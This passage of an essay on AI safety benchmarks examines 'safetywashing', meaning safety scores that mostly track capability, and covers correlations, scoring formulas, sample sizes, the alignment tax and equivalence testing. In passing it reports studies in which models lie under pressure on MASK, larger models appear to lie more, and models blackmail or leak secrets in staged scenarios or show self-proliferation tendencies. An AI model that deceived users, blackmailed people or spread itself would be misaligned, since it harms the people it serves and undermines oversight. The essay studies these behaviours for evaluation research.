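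Rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, so the paper also considers the slope, which is how much a safety score changes as the capabilities score rises. A benchmark is most open to misuse if both the correlation and the slope are high. The models' scores on MACHIAVELLI, for instance, barely differ, so nobody could advertise much progress on it.

### Plausible arguments on both sides

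Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are liable to safetywashing, which means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. A developer could train a larger model, report higher scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, and describe this as safety progress without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "jangle fallacy", the belief that two things must be different because they have different names.

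"Safetywashing" also concludes that people can't predict these correlations by argument. For most safety areas, it lists the usual arguments for and against working on the area and calls them all dubious. One argument about adversarial robustness holds that it concerns rare corner cases, while intelligence concerns typical performance. The opposing argument holds that a superintelligent system wouldn't be fooled by a slightly altered input, so scale will solve the problem. The first argument fails on ANLI, where scores have an 81.5% correlation with general capabilities, and the second gets no support from GCG, where the correlation is −28.4%. The argument that smarter AIs will be more moral fits the results on ETHICS but fails badly on sycophancy.

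The paper suggests that, within ethics, scores on tests of what a model knows rise with general capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves don't. It warns readers not to rely on this pattern without measuring. The warning may seem excessive, since the same distinction fits most of the results table quite well.

### Working on what scale doesn't solve

The practical advice borrows from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton observed that methods that can use ever more computing power overtake methods tuned for a fixed amount. If a safety property reliably improves as models grow, capabilities researchers will improve it whether or not they care about safety. Safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy in the 2024 results. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the paper,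 adds that this is urgent because, if AI systems come to do most AI research, the computing budget for safety may be small, and people could waste it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

Ren and colleagues recommend safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability, but a successful safety technique can raise that correlation. Suppose someone invents a training technique that makes models harder to jailbreak as they get larger, and every developer adopts it. Scores on jailbreak tests would then start to correlate with capability, and by the paper's standard the tests would become open to safetywashing. This would still be excellent news, because further scaling would now improve robustness. Ren and colleagues accept this and say that researchers should judge a new technique partly by whether it ties safety to scale. Seeking both low-correlation benchmarks and techniques that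 raise those correlations is consistent only if people keep replacing benchmarks as problems go away.

They first recommend that every new safety benchmark come with its capabilities correlation. They also want benchmark designers to look for safety properties that are separable from capability. For truthfulness, that would mean testing honesty or calibration alone. Finally, they ask developers not to claim safety improvements without differential progress, and to recheck old benchmarks whenever new training techniques come into use. The advice applies to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, not to diagnostic tests, which only show whether a model has reached some threshold of ability.

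Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues describe it as partly a matter of association, where work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety work by default, even if the same work by other people would have counted as ordinary capabilities research. Companies also like to appear responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators, and a safety score that rises with every new model helps them do so. Researchers who need grants from safety funders have a similar reason to describe their work as safety.

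Ren and colleagues doubt that, as an alternative to new benchmarks, a rule to compare safety methods only on the same model, or to adjust scores for capability, would last. Early work on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or noisy pictures used a metric that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers drifted to simpler metrics that didn't. Holding the model constant has remained common in one area they mention, the detection of unfamiliar inputs. But they expect that once a metric becomes popular, the pressure to raise it by any means will usually override such rules.

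### Newer models

The strongest chat models in the study were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Ren and colleagues added in an appendix, scored clearly above every open model. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the correlations in the table describe older models and may not hold for current ones.

The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can change, as it did for TruthfulQA. Scores first fell as models grew, because larger models were better at repeating popular misconceptions, and only later began to rise with scale. According to the forum summary, it was reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

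Nobody seems to have repeated the full calculation on newer models. The closest study is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They discarded eight benchmarks, either because the best models barely differed from the middling ones or because the scores depended too much on how a model formatted its answers. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining benchmarks instead of building a capabilities score.

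Desai and colleagues' results broadly agree with the 2024 findings. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests rank the models in much the same order, as they would if both depended on a single general ability. Safety tests that share a label often give conflicting results. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tend to correlate more strongly, in either direction, with capability tests than with tests of other safety properties. But the average difference is only 0.04, which is weak support for calling these tests capability measures. The pattern hasn't faded over time, as the difference was 0.04 for models released before October 2024 and 0.06 for later ones.

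The predicted reversal for sycophancy hasn't clearly happened either. The same sycophancy questions are one of three tests in the unsafe behaviour group, which still has a strong negative correlation with capability. But the other two tests, one of which is WMDP, could explain this correlation.

In 2024 a low score on WMDP usually meant that a model knew little about weapons. It can now also mean that the model knows the answers but declines to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues asked it, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. If more developers train their models to refuse such questions, the strong negative correlation with capability should weaken, even though the models' knowledge will have kept growing.

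### How far the habit has spread

The first recommendation has had some effect, beginning with the group that made it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy. For each of 1,500 examples, they gave a model a prompt that created a reason to lie, then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed. A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if the belief is false. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This is what the second recommendation asked for. A developer can't raise the honesty score just by training a bigger model, and the same examples show how much the accuracy score gains from scale.

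*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how prone AI agents are to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was also among the least safe.

Both benchmarks test what models do under pressure or temptation, but one has a clearly negative correlation with capability and the other's is close to zero. The teams used different models and different measures of capability, so the exact correlations aren't comparable. Neither result suggests that models will start behaving well just because they become more capable.

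Other researchers now measure capability with three of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues flagged in 2024 as too close to it. This is probably the best evidence that the 2024 diagnosis was right about those three. *PropensityBench* used ratings from LMArena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 paper had listed as an alignment benchmark. Desai and colleagues counted TruthfulQA among their tests of knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined MMLU with GPQA, which the 2024 table had listed as a safety benchmark. They also found that one benchmark's correlation with MMLU was 0.71 or 0.16, depending on the metric.

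*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* goes beyond reporting a correlation and removes capability from alignment scores. It combines several capability results into one composite, predicts each alignment score from that composite, and keeps only the residuals. In a principal component analysis of these residuals, the first component explained 28.8% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. In that set of models, alignment scores therefore still had something in common that the capability composite did not predict. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) also found a common factor across 24 leading models tested on 904 scenarios, in many of which good behaviour had drawbacks. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. Removing capability first is a way to test whether such a factor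 reflects more than general ability.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares its measure of harmful behaviour after reinforcement learning with nine known metrics, including model size, a capability score and sycophancy. Size and capability were related to the measure in all three settings tested. In one setting, though, leaving out a single model could lower the correlation with capability to 0.10, because the result relied heavily on a very small Qwen model with the lowest capability score.

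Some researchers now report how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, but there is still no standard way to do so. One team measures capability by training compute, another by leaderboard votes, and others by composites of whatever benchmarks they have. As a result, readers usually can't use the published correlations to compare two safety benchmarks.

There is less sign of change in what developers publish. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark reported for recent commercial releases. In their data, it correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An improvement that a company reports may therefore reflect better reading comprehension rather than less bias.

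## What a capabilities correlation does and does not show

A safety benchmark can correlate strongly with capabilities and still measure safety well, although Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Suppose that models that plan better cause fewer accidents. A good test of how often models cause accidents would then rank them in nearly the same order as a maths exam would.

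Which explanation is right should matter a lot to someone choosing a research topic, but it doesn't matter to a developer who wants a rising score to advertise, since the score goes up either way. There are also more mundane explanations for a high correlation, including other traits that capable models share, the researchers' choice of models to test and the formula they used to turn answers into a score.

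### Newer models have also had more safety training

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers have had more safety research to draw on. Capability and safety scores could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. We would then learn from the correlation how developers had behaved, but little about the benchmark.

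In this invented example, the developers of three newer models have added a round of safety training:

| Model | Generation | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | older | 1 | 3 |
| Larch | older | 2 | 1 |
| Maple | older | 3 | 2 |
| Oak | newer | 4 | 6 |
| Pine | newer | 5 | 4 |
| Rowan | newer | 6 | 5 |

Across all six models, the squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66, which would usually be read as a sign that the test largely measures capability. Within each generation, though, the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Greater capability goes with slightly less safety in both generations, but the extra training hides this when all six models are ranked together.

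Ren and colleagues partly answer this by also testing base models, which have had no post-training. If safety training had produced the TruthfulQA correlation, the correlation should mostly disappear among base models. It falls only from 81.2% to 69.7%, and the correlation for MT-Bench, the test of short conversations, falls from 78.7% to 64.2%. This is decent evidence that post-training isn't the main cause of either correlation. It doesn't rule out changes to pre-training, such as cleaner text in newer models, which no one can remove afterwards.

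One of the paper's authors replied to the reader's objection and largely accepted it. The author wrote that the correlations don't establish cause, and that the method makes most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. A proper experiment would involve training models of several sizes with one fixed safety recipe, then training one size with several recipes. Capability would be the cause if scores changed only with model size, and safety training would be the cause if they changed only with the recipe.

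Wang and colleagues come closest to the second half, although they only observed models that companies had already released. They scored models on how often they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in staged scenarios, with 1 meaning always. Three models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA got 0.99 (OpenAI's o3-mini), 0.70 (xAI's Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3). Something other than exam performance accounts for most of that gap, probably the developers' training choices. The correlation between capability and this kind of safety also differed by developer. It was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four Mistral models, though groups that small are weak evidence.

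If safety training has been raising a score, the advice to leave the problem it measures to capabilities researchers could backfire, because the score would keep rising only as long as somebody kept doing the safety work.

### How many models are enough

Wang and colleagues tested whether benchmarks for AI agents could stand in for one another, and they reported their early mistakes as well as their final results. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. Its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on their first nine models, but 0.16 on twenty.

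They had also seen an apparent trade-off. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which sets an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of them it completes. Models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to complete more of the harmful tasks. Across eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from those eighteen, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

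That is about what chance alone would produce. If two rankings have nothing to do with each other, their correlation still varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models:

| Models | Standard deviation of a chance correlation | Probability of at least 0.5, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | about 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 0.35 | about 1 in 6 |
| 18 | 0.24 | about 1 in 30 |
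| 26 | 0.20 | about 1 in 100 |

The early correlation of 0.85 is harder to attribute to chance, because two unrelated rankings of nine models would agree that closely less than 1% of the time. It is more likely that the first nine models weren't typical of the rest, which a formula for random error can't correct for.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a much better basis, but the uncertainty is still large. By a standard approximation, TruthfulQA's measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from 0.61 to 0.91, so its high correlation is real. The 0.33 for Discrim-Eval, which tests fair treatment in decisions such as loans, is compatible with a true value from −0.08 to 0.64. With 26 models, a correlation must be about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero, and 0.40 is also the paper's cut-off for a low correlation. A "low" result may therefore mean that there is no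 relationship, or that there is a moderate one that 26 models are too few to detect.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every model were independent. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so three Llama models provide less evidence than three unrelated models. In Wang and colleagues' data, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm from +0.02 to −0.22 or +0.39, depending on the developer.

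Adding models to a sample can also change the correlation, because the new models may differ from the original ones. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44. When the team added 19 others, mostly newer, it weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 alone it was +0.07. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the relationship changed over time or never existed.

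### The same answers under different formulas

A capabilities correlation can depend heavily on the scoring formula. Ren and colleagues used two formulas to score calibration on the same MMLU questions. One score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 20.1% correlation.

The first was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. The simplest version looks only at the answer the model chose. Take all the answers given with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. A right answer has a squared gap of (1 − c)² and a wrong one has c², so the average is:

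a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c²

Adding and subtracting a² splits this into two parts:

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, each averaged over every level of confidence. The first, calibration error, is zero when the share of right answers equals the confidence. The second, refinement, does not directly compare that share with the confidence. It is largest when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all of them are. RMS calibration error is the square root of the averaged first part alone.

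Two invented models show what happens when people compare models by Brier score, where lower is better:

| Model | Right answers | Confidence, always | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Pine | 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Oak is perfectly calibrated and Pine is overconfident, yet Pine has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Real models differ widely in accuracy, and the refinement part usually makes up most of the score, so the Brier score ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does. A model can also reduce the refinement part without becoming more accurate, by assigning higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

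Using RMS calibration error, Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an error 11.5% higher on average. The Brier score tends to obscure this difference.

R-Judge has a similar problem with its main score, F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly unsafe records that it catches. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527:

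F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models they scored, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

F1 also has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, compared with 0.16 for specificity. Choosing a safety metric only for its low correlation with capabilities would therefore favor specificity, even though a program that answers "harmless" every time, and so misses every threat, gets a perfect specificity of 1. Specificity doesn't measure whether a model notices danger, which is half the task, and that probably explains much of its low correlation.

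### How well MASK separates honesty from accuracy

In the MASK results, accuracy rose with training compute while honesty fell. Whether the fall is real depends on how the benchmark handles models that don't know the answer.

Ren and colleagues find out what a model believes by asking it the same neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, adding two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model has no clear belief and can't be lying. It can also dodge the question under pressure. The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so dodging and having no clear belief both count in the model's favour. Scale Labs acknowledges on its public leaderboard, *MASK*, that unclear beliefs raise a model's score.

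Small models have unclear beliefs more often, and the team's published results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family show how this affects the score. The last column, calculated from those results, excludes every case where the model neither told the truth nor lied.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Honest | Lies | Neither | Main honesty score | Honest, as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
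| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 73.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 48% |
| 7 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% | 43% |
| 14 | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 52.3% | 36% |
| 32 | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 56.1% | 40% |
| 72 | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 50.8% | 32% |

The smallest model gets the highest main score mostly because it lacks definite answers. Its 84.6% beats the 73.4% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave honest answers three times as often. But the score in the last column also falls as the models get larger, from 51% to 32%, and the rank correlation with size is −0.96 for both scores. These models come from one developer and one generation, so the usual worry that newer models have had more safety training applies much less. Within this family, bigger models do seem to lie more.

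Not all other families follow the pattern. For Llama 3.1, the share in the last column would be 44% for the smallest model, 38% for the middle one and 44% for the largest.

A reader who commented on the benchmark's announcement did a similar calculation across all the published models. The correlation between honesty and accuracy was −72% with the main score and −57% without the "neither" cases. Ren and colleagues accept that the size of the effect depends on the metric. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale but unsure whether it gets worse.

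Even the more modest claim seems to depend on which models are tested. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* found positive correlations between MASK leaderboard scores and three capability tests: 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench (a regularly updated mix of tasks), and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard academic test). Only the last was compatible with zero. The leaderboard includes newer models than the original study, and some of them score over 90%.

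Developers' choices are a likely reason for the change of sign. Claude Sonnet 4 and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro are both very capable models from 2025, but on the leaderboard Claude scores about 95% and Gemini about 56%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a similar gap between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 88.3%, and the other models it was compared with, at around 45%. The score can also be changed without changing the model's size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it was answering.

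Even if MASK separates honesty from accuracy, it may not measure honesty well. The MASK team's own hand labels agreed with the automatic scoring in 86.4% of cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a less favorable check, in which another AI read whole transcripts, including the instructions, and judged whether the model had lied. The AI often disagreed with MASK's labels, and when the researchers read examples themselves, they frequently sided with the AI. They consider this less of a problem for comparing models than for identifying individual lies.

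### Negative correlations and flat slopes

WMDP's biology questions have a capabilities correlation of −87.5% when the score is reversed so that knowing less counts as safer. *Safetywashing* treats WMDP as generally not prone to safetywashing. That is correct, because training a bigger model will lower the safety score.

WMDP biology is closely related to general capability, even though its correlation with capability is negative. The negative sign comes from reversing the benchmark's scores. Without the reversal, the correlation is +87.5%, as one would expect of a biology exam. Squaring the correlation removes the sign and shows how closely two rankings are related. The result is 0.77 for WMDP biology and 0.66 for TruthfulQA. By this measure, WMDP biology is more closely related to general capability than TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues criticise most.

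The sign of the correlation shows whether safety scores rise or fall as capability increases, and its size shows how closely the two are related. A strongly negative correlation can mislead people too, because the developer of a weak model could present its lack of ability as safety. AgentHarm has this weakness because it counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the eighteen models on AgentHarm but was barely better than chance on R-Judge, so some of its apparent safety may just be incompetence.

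A high correlation can also go with a negligible slope. Here are the five invented models from the first example of rank correlation again, with the same capability scores and the same first safety test, and a new third test:

| Model | Capability | Safety test 1 | Safety test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 30 | 70.0 |
| Birch | 50 | 45 | 70.2 |
| Cedar | 60 | 42 | 70.4 |
| Elm | 70 | 60 | 70.5 |
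| Fir | 90 | 61 | 70.9 |

Test 3 has a correlation of 1 with capability, and test 1 has a correlation of 0.9. In straight-line fits, ten extra points of capability add about 6.1 points on test 1 and 0.18 on test 3. No realistic gain in capability could match a safety method that adds 5 points to test 3, since the trend would require 285 extra points of capability. Training a better model improves test 1 far more easily than test 3, even though test 1 has the lower correlation.

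A reader of the forum summary noted that slope adds less information than it seems to. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope is r × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores), so if we already know r and the spread of capability scores, the slope adds only the spread of safety scores. The reader suggested reporting that spread directly, or using the slope alone. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed, and added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

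A small slope can still matter. On a test that models already pass 99% of the time, a gain of half a percentage point would halve the failures.

### Whether safety tests agree with each other

A capabilities correlation does not show what a benchmark measures. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. Tests of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). A capabilities correlation is roughly the second check without the first, with capability as the different trait.

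Desai and colleagues adapted both checks for their 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Researchers usually compare a new test with one they already trust, but there are hardly any such benchmarks for AI. The team therefore grouped benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared the groups. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks were often near zero or negative.

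In one comparison, the team looked at tests of gender bias and racial bias. If the tests measured these two things, a gender test should agree best with other gender tests. Instead, the gender and race parts of the same benchmark agreed better with each other than with parts of other benchmarks on the same kind of bias. This should worry anyone who cites "a bias benchmark" as evidence. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring method also predicted agreement better than the subject did, especially when another AI did the grading.

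A multiple-choice safety test might correlate with capability benchmarks partly because of its format, since most of the standard benchmarks are multiple choice or have one exact answer. This objection applies less to TruthfulQA, because the forum summary also reports a high correlation for a version in which models write their own answers.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabeled. They compared the average strength of a benchmark's correlations, ignoring sign, with tests of a suspected alternative and with tests that shared its label. For BBQ accuracy, the correlations with reasoning tests were stronger by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). This makes sense because if a passage doesn't say which of two people is strong, a biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly.

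A second bias test asks models to predict from someone's personal details whether they earn over $50,000, then penalises different results for different groups. Its results were more like those of a knowledge test, with a difference of 0.14. Models that know more about real inequality may reproduce it in their predictions. The same procedure can also support a test's label. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, had much more in common with other tests of excessive refusal than with any kind of capability test.

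Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because bias may be several different problems. Desai and colleagues compare it to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs, such as pulse and breathing, that needn't go together. The team didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the tests, so two tests can agree simply because both depend on it.

Wang and colleagues removed the effect of capability, at least as far as MMLU and GPQA measure it. They predicted each model's safety ranks from its capability rank, then correlated the residuals. The residuals for AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this correlation is evidence of convergent validity. It supports the claim that AgentHarm measures a safety property better than any low correlation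 with capability would. However, the sample includes so few developers that the plausible range for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

### What the measure can support

The case against TruthfulQA holds up because its correlation is too high to be chance, persists among base models and in a second answer format, and comes with a steep slope. The results for the benchmarks with correlations of around 0.3 in either direction are much less certain, and 26 models from 2024 or earlier are not enough evidence to describe those benchmarks as independent of capability.

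A capabilities correlation is useful for questioning claims of safety progress if it comes with the list of models, the exact scoring formula, a margin of error and the spread of safety scores. Calculating one needn't take much computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but they released all their results, so the designer of a new safety test could run it on some of the same models and compare the scores with those results.

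A benchmark's capabilities correlation can't show whether a particular safety method advances general capabilities. The Brier score nearly duplicates accuracy across different models, but it works well for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model, because accuracy then barely changes and most of the difference in score comes from calibration. Someone who looked only at the 95.5% capabilities correlation would wrongly reject a good calibration technique as capabilities research.

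## Measuring what one safety method does to capability

Calibration training shows how far a method's effect on capability can differ from what its benchmark's correlation suggests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing confidently. Their method also makes the model state its confidence q, then subtracts the squared gap between q and the outcome:

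reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore has no incentive to give wrong answers on purpose with zero confidence, even though doing so would make it perfectly calibrated.

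The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. Lower is better for both calibration scores.

| Calibration score | HotpotQA, where accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1% | Six other tests, where accuracy went from 53.9% to 56.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (95.5% correlation with accuracy across models) | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Calibration error (20.1% correlation) | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |

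Ren and colleagues calculated the correlations using RMS calibration error. Damani and colleagues used a similar measure that averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without squaring them.

On HotpotQA, the method greatly improved the Brier score, which correlates strongly with capability, but accuracy fell slightly. On the other tests, it improved calibration error, which correlates weakly with capability, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The same method fills all four cells of the table because the change in capability depends on which questions the researchers ask, not on how they score calibration. Capability gains can be larger, as they were for software repair in the experiment that devoted 5% of training to alignment data.

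### The same model with and without the method

A capability delta is the change in a model's capability results when researchers apply one method to it and keep everything else equal:

capability delta = score after training with the method − score after ordinary training of equal cost

Both training runs start from the same model and use the same amount of computing power and data, and both resulting models take the same tests.

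Comparing the new model with the untouched one is simpler than using a control run, but it can be badly misleading. Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly before any of this training and 62.1% after calibration training, an apparent gain of 22.4 points. But ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.0%, so the capability delta is −0.9 points, and any developer could have had the whole gain without training for calibration. The control run also guards against the opposite error, which is blaming the safety method for forgetting that almost any kind of extra training can cause.

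The right control isn't always obvious. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a training method for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. RECAP starts some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage, such as one that justifies helping with a crime, and rewards the model for recovering. The control used the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them maths problems, without the flawed openings, so the delta shows what those openings add. Measuring how much the safety prompts reduce capability would have required a different control, with the whole training budget used for maths.

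Two models' scores on the same test can also differ because of how their answers are extracted. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and the same model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Safety training often changes how a model words its answers, so a difference in scores may partly reflect formatting rather than capability.

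Longer reasoning can itself raise accuracy, and on the six other tests the calibrated model wrote about 300 tokens per answer while the control wrote 142. Damani and colleagues checked for this effect by telling the calibrated model to skip its analysis of uncertainty. It then wrote 179 tokens per answer and scored 56.5%, so the extra writing doesn't explain the gain.

### Why most papers look for a tax

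The alignment tax is the loss of capability that a safety method causes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues with the first study of it. In 2022, OpenAI measured an alignment tax in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training on human preferences lowered the model's scores on several reading and translation tests, and mixing some of the original pre-training text into that training recovered much of the loss.

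Many researchers now treat the tax as the only possible side effect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice", which leaves no room for a gain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do calculate a change that can go either way, though they compare the trained model with the untouched one. They then turn it into a tax:

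tax = max(score before − score after, 0)

A safety method that lowers a capability score by 3 points has a tax of 3, but methods that raise the score by 3 points and by 30 points both have a tax of 0.

Their training method has the same asymmetry. At each step, it calculates one update that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. The product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative when the two conflict. The method then replaces the safety update with

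g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / |g_r|²] × g_r

This removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. If the two updates point in similar directions, the minimum is 0 and the safety update is unchanged, including any part that improves reasoning. A researcher who wanted no capability externality could delete "min(0, …)" and keep only the product. The safety update would then neither improve nor worsen reasoning, at least for small steps.

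Researchers look for losses because a developer won't adopt a safety method that makes its product worse, and hardly anyone complains when a product gets better. As a result, "capability preserved" usually means only that capability didn't fall. *ReSI* (2026), for example, describes capabilities as broadly retained after its safety training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scores changed by −0.90 to +2.30 points for three of its models and fell further for the fourth. Peng and colleagues say that their method "preserves" mathematical reasoning, although their maths scores went up.

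### Testing for equivalence

The usual statistical test checks whether the results rule out a change of zero. If they don't, the researchers may have asked too few questions to detect a change, though people tend to conclude that nothing changed. An equivalence test checks whether the results rule out a change larger than a stated limit, called the margin. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the usual 5% level, a method passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin.

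These four results are invented, with a margin of 2 points either way:

| Method | Measured change | 90% interval | Difference detected? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 | no | yes |
| H | +1.2 | +0.6 to +1.8 | yes | yes |
| J | +1.5 | −1.5 to +4.5 | no | no |
| K | +4.0 | +3.0 to +5.0 | yes | no |

Method J is the worrying case because a paper could truthfully report no significant change in capability even though the results are compatible with a gain of more than 4 points. Method H's gain is almost certainly real but smaller than the limit. *NOLLI* (2026), which gave models puzzles in both English and Korean, is a real example of this second case. For four of the twelve models tested for equivalence, the difference between languages was statistically significant but at most 4.8 points, and the margin was 10.

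A 10-point margin would be useless for measuring capability externalities, since few safety methods would change capabilities by more than that. The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs and found five pairs equivalent at a strict margin and all ten equivalent at a margin 50% larger. Researchers therefore need to state the margin before they see the results.

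Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored in fewer bits to save memory, was as good as the original. None had declared in advance what margin of difference would still count as equally good, and none had released the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. The same statistics apply to any two similar models, including a model before and after safety training.

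Someone who cares only about capability gains needs just one of the two tests, the one that shows the gain is below the limit. The same test could also check the strict rule from the safety-capabilities balance, because the rule's allowance ε is such a limit.

### How many questions it takes

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) from the random choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this error with every score and explains how to compare two models.

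Suppose two models each answer n different questions. The errors add up, and the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

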